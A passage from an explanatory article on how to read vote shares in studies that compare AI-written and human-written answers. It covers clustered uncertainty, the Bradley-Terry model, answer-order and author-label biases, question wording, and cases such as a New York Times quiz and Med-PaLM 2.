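One remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data and measures how much the share varies between them. The software library *evalci* (2026) can draw whole groups, such as all the votes of one person, so that the samples differ in who took part. Drawing single votes leaves this variation out. *WorldJen* (2026), a comparison of AI video generators, bases its human ranking on 2,696 votes by seven people, three of whom cast 61% of the votes. Its bootstrap draws single votes, so the intervals show how stable the ranking is for those seven people but not how it might change with seven others.

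No correction works well when there are very few people. According to *GYROval*, a common rule of thumb requires about 50 groups, where each person's votes form one group. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8 to 12% of the time. The 15 voters in the example and the 16 law professors both fall in that range.

Salinas and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals for their shares as if every comparison were independent. They accounted for repeated voters and repeated pairs in their analysis of style, but not in these intervals. Treating all 2,918 votes as independent gives a margin of less than two points. If votes by the same professor had a correlation of 0.1, with about 182 votes per professor, the margin would be about seven points. The AI's 75% would still be far above an even split, but the gap of about one point between the two models' shares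 against the professors could easily be due to chance.

### Few questions, few writers

Questions limit certainty in the same way as voters. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions one could have asked, and divides the uncertainty into two parts. Applied to votes, with Q questions and K independent votes on each, the variance of the average share is

(V + N/K) / Q

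where V is how much the true share varies from question to question and N is the random variation between single votes on the same question. Extra votes make N/K smaller but leave V/Q as it was.

Suppose the 300 votes cover only ten questions, and the AI's true share typically differs by 15 points from one question to another. Even with a million voters, the typical error would be 15/√10, or 4.7 points, which makes the 95% margin about nine points. With five questions, the margin would be about 13 points. This problem affects a quiz in which many New York Times readers voted on just five pairs.

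Zhang and colleagues had 100 people judge each of 132 pairs and took the majority vote in each. Their result for the rewritten AI answers, 67.4%, corresponds to 89 pairs, with a Wilson interval of 59% to 75%. If the result were instead a share of the individual votes, about 13,200 in total, and those votes were independent, the margin would be less than one point. The abstract calls the 67.4% a share of "pairwise preference judgments", which readers could mistake for a share of votes.

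Researchers can ignore the variation between questions if they care only about those 132 pairs. That variation matters if they want to generalize to other questions, as people usually do when they quote such a result.

Pandita and colleagues, by contrast, recommend more raters per item. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, most of their comparisons needed the fewest total ratings when 40 to 100 people rated each conversation. But several of their measures compare a model with the full spread of human opinion on each item, which a few raters can't show. Under Miller's formula, a plain vote share is always more certain when a fixed number of votes is divided among more questions, though such a design reveals little about any single pair.

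The number of human writers also limits certainty, because the vote share depends on which people the researchers recruited, even if all the AI answers come from one model. In the law study, individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their votes against the models. If one teacher wrote all the human answers in the 300-vote example, adding votes and questions would make the comparison with that teacher more precise, but researchers would still learn very little about teachers in general.

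### What to average over

The 75% in the example is an average over votes, so a person who votes three times as often as another has three times the influence. Researchers can also calculate a share for each question, voter or writer and average those shares. This gives the same result as averaging over votes if every question, voter or writer has the same number of votes. Otherwise the results can differ a good deal, as in these four ways of dividing up 225 votes for the AI answers and 75 for the human answers.

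| Average over | How the votes might be distributed | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 225 of 300 for the AI | 75% |
| Questions | AI wins 70% on five questions with 40 votes each, and 85% on five with 20 each | 77.5% |
| Voters | Three people cast 60 votes each, 80% for the AI; twelve cast 10 each, 67.5% for the AI | 70% |
| Writers | AI wins 85% of 200 votes against one teacher, 60% of 50 against another and 50% of 50 against a third | 65% |

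In the last row, most of the votes involve the teacher who does worst. The 75% correctly summarizes the votes, but the 65% is a better measure of how the AI does against a typical one of these teachers. The choice of what to average over can also vary within a study. Salinas and colleagues averaged over votes for the shares and over answers for the rate of harmful answers.

Averages also don't show how voters split on each pair. Suppose the 300 votes cover 75 pairs, with four voters on each. The AI gets 225 votes if every pair splits three to one in its favor. It also gets 225 if all four voters choose the AI answer on 56 pairs and the human answer on 18, and one of the four chooses the AI answer on the remaining pair.

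If readers split on every pair, a quarter of them are dissatisfied with the AI answer on each question. They may be the same people each time, who consistently dislike the model's style, or different people. Finding out requires a record of who cast which vote, which Pandita and colleagues note that evaluations usually lack. If readers are unanimous on every pair, the AI's answer is the worse one on about a quarter of the questions. A school could then please nearly everyone by using the teacher's explanations for those questions and the AI's for the rest, but choosing by question would not help if readers split on every pair.

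The 75% is also less certain in the version where pairs are unanimous, because the second, third and fourth votes on each pair are redundant, so the 300 votes give only about as much information as 75 independent votes. Taking the majority in each pair, as Zhang and colleagues did, would give the AI 100% of the pairs in the split version and 75% in the unanimous version.

### The Bradley-Terry model

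With more than two writers or systems, a table of vote shares soon becomes hard to read, and some pairs may never have been compared directly. Researchers therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each writer or system a strength score. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 work on chess by Ernst Zermelo and collects more than a dozen ways to derive it.

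A vote share of 75% means that the AI wins three votes for every one it loses, so its odds against the teacher are 3 to 1. Suppose the teacher's odds against a student are 2 to 1, and nobody has compared the AI with the student. We could take one vote from each of the two existing comparisons. If the AI beats the teacher and the teacher beats the student, we count a win for the AI over the student. This has a probability of 3/4 × 2/3 = 6/12. If the student beats the teacher and the teacher beats the AI, we count a win for the student, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Any other combination is inconclusive. The AI's odds against the student are therefore 6 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds, 3 and 2.

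The model assumes that odds multiply in this way for all writers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each writer i can have a position λᵢ on a line, and the difference between two positions gives the logarithm of the odds:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i beats j. Solving for this probability gives the usual form of the model:

pᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), with πᵢ = exp(λᵢ)

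The gap between the AI and the teacher is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the gap between the teacher and the student is ln 2, or about 0.69. The AI is therefore 1.79 ahead of the student and should win 86% of the votes between them. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, a 75% share is a gap of 191 points.

If a study has only two sides, the gap is the vote share in other units. The statistical model is useful when writers have faced different opponents. A professor who mostly faced the stronger of two AI models will have a lower vote share than an equally good professor who mostly faced the weaker one, and the statistical model corrects for this. Salinas and colleagues say they use it for this reason.

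That correction depends on strong assumptions. Each writer must have a single strength that applies to every question, voter and opponent. The votes must be independent given these strengths, so repeated voters cause the same problems here. Each writer also needs both wins and losses that connect it to the rest, because a model that wins every vote would get an infinite score.

A single scale can predict votes wrongly even if each voter is consistent. For example, three equally large groups of readers might rank three explanations of why ice floats: an analogy, a diagram in words and a calculation. The first group ranks them in that order. The second puts the diagram first, then the calculation, then the analogy. The third puts the calculation first, then the analogy, then the diagram. Two thirds of readers prefer the analogy to the diagram, two thirds prefer the diagram to the calculation,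 and two thirds prefer the calculation to the analogy. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three explanations the same score, so it predicts a 50% share in every comparison instead of the actual split of two thirds to one third.

The law study allows a rough check of whether odds multiply. Against the professors, Gemini won 75.92% of its votes and NotebookLM won 74.75%. If odds multiply, NotebookLM should win about 48% of its votes against Gemini, but it won 40.36%. Part of the difference could be chance, and treating 16 very different professors as one opponent also distorts the calculation. We would also expect such a difference if voters compare two AI answers by a different standard than they use to compare an AI answer with a human one.

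The basic model also doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the usual workaround, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and two extensions, Rao-Kupper and Davidson, that give ties their own probability. In both extensions, ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer, but Tang and colleagues found hardly any such pattern in their data. They also found that ignoring ties when updating the scores made predictions of later votes 1 to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though those votes included ties. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large fraction of comparisons were ties.

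### How often, not by how much

The gap of 1.10 is calculated entirely from how often the AI's explanations won (75%), so it doesn't measure how much better they are.

Hamilton and colleagues show that the model also follows from a version of Thurstone's idea that voters' impressions vary at random. The share then depends on how large the difference between two answers is relative to this variation. If voters became twice as consistent, for example because they had more time to read, the gap would double from 1.10 to 2.20, the odds would rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the AI's share would rise from 75% to 90%, even though neither answer had changed. A small advantage that nearly everyone notices can therefore produce a higher share than a large one that voters often miss.

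A side can win most of the votes and still be worse on average. Suppose the voters had also scored each answer out of ten. The AI's answer was one point better in the 225 votes it won, perhaps because it read more smoothly, and six points worse in the 75 it lost, because it contained a serious mistake. The AI's vote share is 75%, but its average score is 0.75 points below the teacher's. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* found a similar contrast between models: average scores tended to penalize those that made rare but significant errors, while pairwise comparisons could still identify them as strong. Which method is more useful depends on how much harm a bad answer does. For a student who will read only one explanation before an exam, a six-point failure may matter more than several one-point improvements.

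## Answer order and author labels

Some votes depend on which answer the voter saw first, or on who the voter thinks wrote each one, rather than on the texts themselves. The calculations so far do not account for either effect. Both can move a vote share by several percentage points, and an author label can turn a narrow win into a clear defeat.

### What order does to a share

A position effect is a change in votes that comes from where or in what order an answer appears, whatever it says. Suppose a fifth of the votes go to whichever answer is on the left, perhaps because some voters skim the second answer or can't decide. In the remaining votes, people judge the texts and choose the AI's answer 80% of the time. If the AI's answer is always on the left, it gets its share of the judged votes plus all of the others:

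0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 84%

If it is always on the right, it gets only 64%, although the texts and the voters are the same.

The usual remedy is to let software choose the side at random, as in the law study. Each answer then gets about half of the votes that depend on position. If p is the fraction of such votes and q is the AI's share of the rest, its overall share is

(1 − p)q + p/2

which comes to 74% in this example. Oddly, that is further from 80% than the 84% was. Randomizing doesn't necessarily make the error smaller, but it makes the direction predictable, because the share always moves towards 50%. The AI's lead over an even split shrinks by the fraction p, here from 30 points to 24. If the AI had won only 20% of the judged votes, its share would have risen to 26%.

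With random order, a position effect can't turn a majority into a minority. It can still change the ranking of two models if voters choose by position more often for one of them. For example, a model that wins 80% of the votes where voters judge the answers wins only 68% overall if voters choose by position in 40% of its votes. A model that wins 75% of the votes where voters judge the answers ranks above it, with 72.5% overall, if voters choose by position in only 10%.

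How often the software randomizes the sides also matters. If it does so once per question and shows everyone the same layout, a study with ten questions has about a one in six chance of putting the AI's answer on the left for at least seven of them. With seven on the left, the expected share in the example is 78% instead of 74%, and adding voters would not correct this. Randomizing the sides again for every vote avoids the problem.

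Showing each pair in both orders balances the positions exactly and lets researchers measure the effect of position. If different people see the two orders, the AI's share on the left (84%) minus its share on the right (64%) gives p, the share of voters who rely on position. Researchers who randomize the order can make the same comparison if they record the side for each vote. But the comparison doesn't detect position habits that cancel out. If half of the voters who rely on position favor the left and half favor the right, the AI gets 74% on both sides and the difference is zero, although these voters still move the AI's overall share towards 50% by as much as before.

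Detecting position bias requires the same person to judge the same pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A voter who picks the AI's answer both times was probably judging the text, while one who picks the left both times may have been choosing by position. But someone who tosses a coin each time will pick the left twice in a quarter of pairs and the right twice in another quarter. The method also doubles the number of votes needed, and voters may remember their first choice.

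### How much order affects people

In each of the following measurements, both answers came from language models. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had several annotators compare each pair of answers and combined their votes. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and had no overall preference in the rest. Most of the gap comes from weak preferences, with the second answer rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

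Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The response that annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, or better models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators also scored each response for helpfulness. The second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This gap is about as large as the gap in the votes, which is consistent with the second responses being better. But annotators gave these scores in the same session, just before voting, so order may have affected the scores too.

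Even if order explains the whole gap, the effect is small. The second response won 53.3% of the decided tasks, as we would expect with equally good answers if position settled about 6.5% of votes. In a study with random order, an effect of that size would lower an 80% share for the AI to about 78%. With a fixed order, the AI's share would be 75% if its answer always came first and 81% if it always came second.

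*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answer order affects votes. It compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three native speakers voting on each pair, and repeated a tenth of the pairs with the sides swapped. The human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average. This is reassuring, but a majority of three is more consistent than a single voter. If each voter departs from their usual choice 10% of the time, a single voter gives the same verdict twice in 82% of cases, and the majority does so in about 95%. Some models also wrote ungrammatical answers or gibberish, which voters can reject on either side. Order probably matters more when both answers are good.

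In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had each of 75 crowd workers judge 15 pairs twice, once in each order. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the more common position (first or second). Random picking would give about 25% for each position. If the rate for the other position was close to zero, position decided about a fifth of the pairs. If it was also near 20%, the workers didn't favour either position but were often guessing. In both cases, random order would pull a vote share towards 50%.

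The error that remains after randomizing is probably a couple of points for careful voters, but it could be six or more for hurried crowd workers. None of these measurements includes a human-written answer, and voters may rely less on position when the two texts are easier to tell apart.

AI judges can be far more sensitive to order. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed a 2025 experiment on "AI–AI bias", in which language models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. Every pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs with a record of positions, order decided the choice on between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. At that median, a side that won 80% of the other items would have a share of only 68% overall. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and the effect depends on the task as well as the model.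 In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4's verdicts were also over 90% consistent.

### Telling voters who wrote the answers

An author label is a statement to the voter, true or false, that a person or an AI wrote a text. Researchers can't randomize true labels, because the AI's answer always carries the AI label. If voters favor human authors, true labels therefore bias the votes against the AI's answer, just as always placing it on the side voters favor less would.

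Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, tested author labels on answers to 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as why bugs fly into lights and what a black hole is. Each question had one human answer from the site and one AI answer each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The 846 participants each saw up to five questions and, for each, chose between the human answer and one of the AI answers. The researchers told 401 participants where the answers came from and did not tell the other 445.

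| Participants | Votes | Human answer | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the source | 2,006 | 588 (29%) | 1,418 (71%) |
| Told the source | 1,773 | 583 (33%) | 1,190 (67%) |

Two thirds of the votes still went to the AI after people knew which answers it had written. The paper's full title, which ends with "Until They Know It's AI", suggests instead that the preference disappears. *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, HSE University, similarly describes a significant shift towards human-written answers without mentioning that the AI answers still won.

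Even the shift of 3.6 points is uncertain. If the votes were independent, its margin of error would be about 3.0 points. With about 4.5 votes per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin grows to about 3.4 points, so the interval only just excludes zero. Parshakov and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but they grouped the votes by gender when calculating its uncertainty. Two or three groups are far too few for this method to be reliable, and grouping by gender doesn't account for repeated votes by the same person. The same problem affects their findings that labels mattered for men but not women, and mattered more for people who can program.

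The AI answers were also longer, averaging 283 to 351 words depending on the model, compared with 265 for the human answers. The extra length may have raised the AI's share in both groups, but it can't explain the difference between the groups, since both saw the same answers.

### Swapping the labels

A stronger test is to give some voters false labels. If people prefer whichever text has the human label, the AI's share of votes should fall with true labels and rise with swapped ones. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran this test with crowd workers on three tasks in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. Voters chose the more readable of two encyclopedia introductions, the better summary of a news article, or the more persuasive of two arguments. The researchers collected 1,800 votes for each combination of task and labeling, and nobody voted under more than one labeling for the same task.

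*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used a literary task. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and the researchers had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Each of 556 people judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the intended style. The table shows how often voters in the two studies chose the AI's text.

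| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable introduction (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summary (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive argument (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Style exercise (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

In all four tasks, the AI narrowly won when the texts had no labels. With true labels it lost or roughly tied, and it won clearly when voters thought a person had written its text. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the human label as "over 30%", which is a relative increase. In the readability task, adding true labels raised the human text's share from 48.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 16 percentage points, or about a third.

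As with position, if a fraction of votes simply follows the human label, that fraction equals the AI's share of votes with swapped labels minus its share with true ones. This gives 32 to 37% for the crowd workers' tasks and 14% for the style exercises. For the style exercises, the unlabeled share then predicts an AI share of 47.7% with true labels and 61.4% with swapped ones, which almost matches the results. The fit is worse for news summaries, where both predictions are about five points too low. Real voters probably weigh a label along with the text instead of either following or ignoring it.

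By the same calculation, labels determined only about 5% of votes on the Quora and Stack Overflow answers. It isn't clear why this is so much lower, because the texts, labels and voters all differed between the studies. Crowd workers comparing two similar summaries may use a label as a shortcut, whereas people who want to know how to undo a change in software may care mainly about whether the answer is useful.

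The wording of a label may also matter. Haverals and Martin labeled the human passages with Queneau's name, so some voters may have deferred to a famous author rather than to human authors in general. They repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", using only language models as judges, and found a similar effect. In the original experiment, those models were more biased than people, choosing the AI text 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones.

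### The same pattern in fiction

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested author labels on short stories, using ratings instead of votes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and was told, correctly or incorrectly, who wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, particularly when they believed a person had written them.

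Each person read only one story, so nobody could compare a human text with an AI text. The label effect therefore doesn't depend on seeing the labels "human" and "AI" side by side, which might prompt voters to take a position on AI writing. The result for the texts themselves is weaker evidence, because three human stories and three AI stories can't represent human and AI fiction in general.

The label effect in creative writing also appears in much larger samples. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated them lower when they thought a machine had written them. This held for poetry and prose, for different emotional tones, and for stories about people, animals, aliens and robots.

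### When voters guess the author

Voters can still guess who wrote each text when the labels are removed. Suppose 30% of votes go to the text that the voter believes is human, and the AI wins 80% of the rest. The AI's share of all votes is then 71% if voters guess at chance, 65% if they guess correctly 70% of the time, and 56% if they always guess correctly, the same as with true labels. Removing the labels therefore works better the closer voters' guesses are to chance, though even random guesses pull the share towards 50%.

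Zhu and colleagues asked voters who saw no author labels to guess which text was human before choosing the one they preferred. The voters guessed right about 50% of the time for introductions and arguments and 57% for news summaries, so blinding largely worked for these texts. It clearly failed in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where annotators usually recognized the human answer. They still preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of pairs. If they had chosen the human-looking answer in a tenth of all pairs only because they thought a person wrote it, the AI would have won about 66% of the rest.

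If people vote for the text they believe is human, that doesn't prove that the belief influenced their vote. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by human poets, and were also more likely to think that a person had written them. The readers found the AI's poems more straightforward, and they seem to have guessed that a poem was human because they liked it.

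Readers who suspect that AI wrote a text can also have a low opinion of it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), participants read writing samples on freelancers' profiles, judged whether AI had written them and rated their quality. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) summarizes the finding as a tendency to associate AI writing with lower quality. Readers may have rated samples lower because they suspected AI, or suspected AI because they thought the writing was poor.

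Readers can also suspect that AI wrote a human text. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), participants attributed too many project documents to AI, including some written by people. This general suspicion affects a rating more than a paired vote, because a voter who suspects both answers has no reason to favor either.

Researchers can reduce guessing by not mentioning AI. Haverals and Martin didn't mention it in their unlabeled condition, whereas the law professors knew that AI had written some of the answers. Researchers can also wait until all the votes are in before asking for guesses, so that the question can't influence the votes. Counting only the votes of people who guessed wrong would introduce a new bias, because the remaining pairs would tend to be those where the AI's answer read like a person's or the human answer read like a machine's. Assigning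 labels at random avoids this problem, because the researchers then decide what voters believe.

### Whether authorship should count

The argument for treating the blind share as the fair one is that labels change votes without changing the text. In the news task, the human summaries won 60.8% of votes under a human label and 23.5% under an AI label. If the question is which summary is clearer, at least one of those results must be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also checked a sample of the AI texts for invented facts and noticed none, so voters who marked those texts down weren't reacting to invented facts. On this view, an author label is a distraction like position, and researchers should remove it for the same reason.

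True author labels can still be useful, even though false ones mislead people. Explanations contain many claims that a reader can't check, and authorship can be evidence about whether those claims are right. Ruth, the chemistry student, missed the mistake in the AI's explanation of why ice floats. If she had known that a physics teacher wrote the other answer, she might have rightly trusted that one instead.

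Trusting an answer because it is labeled as human-written is a reasonable guide to accuracy only where people make fewer mistakes than AI, and that can change with each new model. In the law study, voters flagged the professors' answers as harmful to learning more than three times as often as the AI's. If those flags are roughly right, students who trusted the professors' answers because of the label would have received harmful answers more often.

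Authorship can also matter for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Haverals and Martin cite research showing that readers interpret a text partly through what they think its author intended. For example, people understand satire better when they know the writer's intent, and students engage more with a historical text when its author seems to be a person with a life of their own. *AI as We Describe It* mentions TikTok users who objected to AI art because they thought it unfairly copied human artists' work. Someone with that objection would choose a picture or text partly by its origin, which a blind vote hides.

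These reasons apply more to some texts than to others. *LLM or Human?* cites research in which employees saw managers as less sincere when the managers relied heavily on AI for their messages. Sincerity matters in a message of thanks but adds little to an explanation of why ice floats. The main legitimate reason to use an author label when judging a factual explanation is as evidence of reliability, and a reader who can check the facts doesn't need it.

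The blind share better measures which explanation voters prefer based on the text alone. The share with true labels is a better guide to what people will choose in practice, since a student who opens a chatbot knows that the answer comes from a machine. The two measures differ by only four points for the Quora and Stack Overflow answers and support the same conclusion, but different texts win under each measure in the readability task.

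People can also react to a label in different ways that an average doesn't show. *LLM or Human?* cites a study in which telling readers about AI assistance lowered their ratings on average but made the ratings vary more, because some readers became very critical while others didn't mind. If a label lowers the AI's share of votes from 71% to 67%, every voter may have become slightly less likely to choose the AI explanation, or a few may have stopped choosing it entirely. A school that wants to offer AI explanations would need to know which, because a small group of students who refuse to read them would need an alternative.

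## The question voters are asked and the expertise they bring

Even when voters see the answers in random order and don't know who wrote them, the vote share depends on what the researchers ask. If they ask Ruth which of the two explanations of why ice floats she likes better, she picks B, with its crowd of people linking arms. If they ask which has fewer errors, the right choice is A, but she would have to know that water is densest near 4 °C. Which is easier to understand depends on the reader, since "open lattice" may confuse a twelve-year-old but won't confuse a chemistry student. If they ask which one to give to a student, Ruth has to weigh all of this for a student she imagines, so two voters can disagree only because they imagine different students.

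Studies have asked voters different questions. Zhu and colleagues asked which of two introductions was more readable, and Salinas and colleagues asked law professors which answer they would rather give to a student. Adewumi, Simistira Liwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of MEGA*, asked university students which of two kinds of AI-written mathematics explanation was better for learning. One kind led the student through small questions and the other gave a step-by-step solution. On the harder set of problems, the guiding questions won 47.5% to 26.7%. A student in a hurry to finish homework might prefer the step-by-step solution and still agree that the guiding questions are better for learning.

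The intended reader can matter as much as the criterion. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (2026), 54 people compared medical notes with AI explanations of them in five scenarios. They preferred the explanation in 70.0% of responses and the original note in 20.7%. On a five-point scale with 3 as neutral, the average preference for the AI was 4.30 when the explanation was for an adult with post-COVID symptoms, but 3.41 when it was for a teenager with chronic migraine. The scenarios differ in illness as well as audience, so we can't say which made the difference. The original notes were also easy to beat, because clinicians usually write them as records, not as explanations for patients.

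### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of The New York Times published a quiz titled "Who's a Better Writer: AI or Humans?" Each reader saw five pairs of short passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the instructions, which were to choose "the sample you like better", regardless of how it may have been written. More than 86,000 people took part, and the main result was 54% for the AI.

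The question in the title differs from the one in the instructions. Someone can enjoy a plain paragraph more than a difficult one and still think the better writer wrote the difficult one. The feedback added to the confusion, because readers who mostly chose the human passages were told they were either "sharply attuned to the qualities that make for great writing" or "a lucky guesser". Nobody can make a lucky guess about what they like, so the feedback treated a question of taste as a test with right answers.

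The Times had AI choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. As the blog post points out, the AI therefore chose the passages it competed against, and not all of them are especially good. There is no evidence that it picked easy ones, but having an editor choose from a fixed list would have removed the doubt. The AI also wrote its passages to stand alone, whereas most of the human ones come from books and depend on the pages around them. FlowingData (2026) similarly objects that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favor human writers for now.

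*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and lists the result for each pair.

| Source of the human passage | Share for the AI |
|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* (literary fiction) | 50% |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* (fantasy) | 49% |
| *The Demon-Haunted World* (science writing) | 65% |
| *Wolf Hall* (historical fiction) | 44% |
| "The Fish" (poetry) | 48% |

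The shares in the table average 51.2%, not 54%. The two figures may come from different days. The 54% may instead be the share of readers who chose the AI at least three times out of five, but if readers' choices on different pairs were independent, the shares in the table would put only about 52% of readers in that group.

Without the science pair, the AI's average is about 48%, so its lead comes entirely from that pair. With five pairs, the 51.2% average has a margin of error of about ten points as an estimate for other passages of this kind, however many readers vote.

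The science pair is also the only one that even loosely resembles explanation. In the human passage, Carl Sagan argues that science is a source of spirituality, because understanding the universe brings elation and humility. In the other, Claude writes that the calcium in our bones formed inside stars, billions of years before the Earth existed. Unlike two explanations of why ice floats, these passages have different aims, and readers may simply have preferred a surprising fact to an argument about spirituality.

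Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* doubts that such quizzes measure preference at all. On this view, readers first decide which passage sounds human and then prefer it for that reason, so the vote mostly measures how well they recognize AI writing. The effect of author labels makes this plausible. But Zhang and colleagues found that people often preferred an AI answer even though they judged the other one more human, which this theory can't explain. They tested answers to practical questions, where readers want something useful, so the theory may fit poems and novels better than explanations.

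### Nine questions about the same answers

When Google's researchers tested Med-PaLM 2, a language model for medicine from 2023, they asked voters nine separate questions about each pair of answers rather than which was better overall. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), physicians compared the model's answers with those of other physicians on 1,066 health questions from the public, such as whether incontinence can be cured. The voters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, Britain and India. They didn't know who had written each answer and could declare a tie.

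The preprint *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) lists all the results. In five of the nine questions, voters pick the worse answer, for example the one that "omits more important information". The table reverses the results for these five, so a high number always favors the side named at the top.

| What the voters compared | Favored the model | Favored the physician | Tie |
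|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of relevant or correct facts | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Agreement with medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Fewer important omissions | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Understanding of the question | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Lower likelihood of harm | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Less severe possible harm | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| Less inaccurate or irrelevant content | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
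| Less demographic bias | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |

The same voters, comparing the same texts, preferred the model's in anywhere from 4% to 80% of pairs, depending on the criterion. Singhal and colleagues correctly summarize this as a preference for the model on eight of nine criteria, but voters saw no difference in 94% of pairs on bias and in about half on the two questions about harm.

The model did worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content. Among voters who saw a difference, about two thirds thought the model's answer contained more of it. The question doesn't separate the two faults. A wrong dose and a needless reminder to drink water both count as content that doesn't belong, so we can't tell from the 26.6% how often the model was wrong.

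Length may explain both the model's biggest win and its only loss. On 140 of the questions, the model's median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was about 338. A longer answer has more room for relevant facts, but also for material that should have been left out. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model.

None of the nine questions is about whether a patient would understand the answer. The one on "reading comprehension" is about whether the writer understood the medical question. Yet the researchers told the physicians to write for a layperson with average reading ability. A physician who left out a rare complication to keep the answer readable could therefore lose the vote on omissions without getting any credit for clarity.

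Physicians also rated answers to the 140 questions one at a time, and the model's answers and the physicians' answers scored nearly the same. The raters judged that 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of the physicians' agreed with medical consensus, and that 88.1% of the model's and 87.1% of the physicians' had no important omissions. So when a voter said that the physician's answer omitted more, that answer was usually still acceptable by itself. Singhal and colleagues say that the separate ratings covered too few answers to detect differences of this size, so they turned to comparing answers in pairs. Paired comparison is more sensitive, but it can also produce a lopsided vote from a small difference.

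The study also had six raters in India with no medical background, but they did not compare the model's answers with physicians' answers. They rated single answers by Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM, and called 64.3% of the newer model's answers extremely helpful, against 17.1% of the older model's. The physicians who rated both models on the same 140 questions found them broadly comparable. The researchers asked laypeople about helpfulness and physicians about consensus, omissions and harm, so the two groups' ratings may differ because of the questions rather than because laypeople and physicians want different things.

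### From clinicians to patients

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues asked clinicians to choose "which response was better" without explaining "better". The 195 questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers. Each had one answer from a physician on the forum and one from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians from a team of five judged each pair, and also rated both answers for quality of information and for empathy.

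The clinicians chose the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 votes. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', a larger relative gap.

In one case, a patient had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised rushing to an emergency room if any developed within a day. The chatbot wrote a much longer reply, with similar warning signs, general advice and a more caring tone. On average, the three clinicians rated the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) and the chatbot's empathy much higher (4.67 against 2.33). All three voted for the chatbot. Someone who saw only the votes might conclude that the chatbot had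 given the better medical information.

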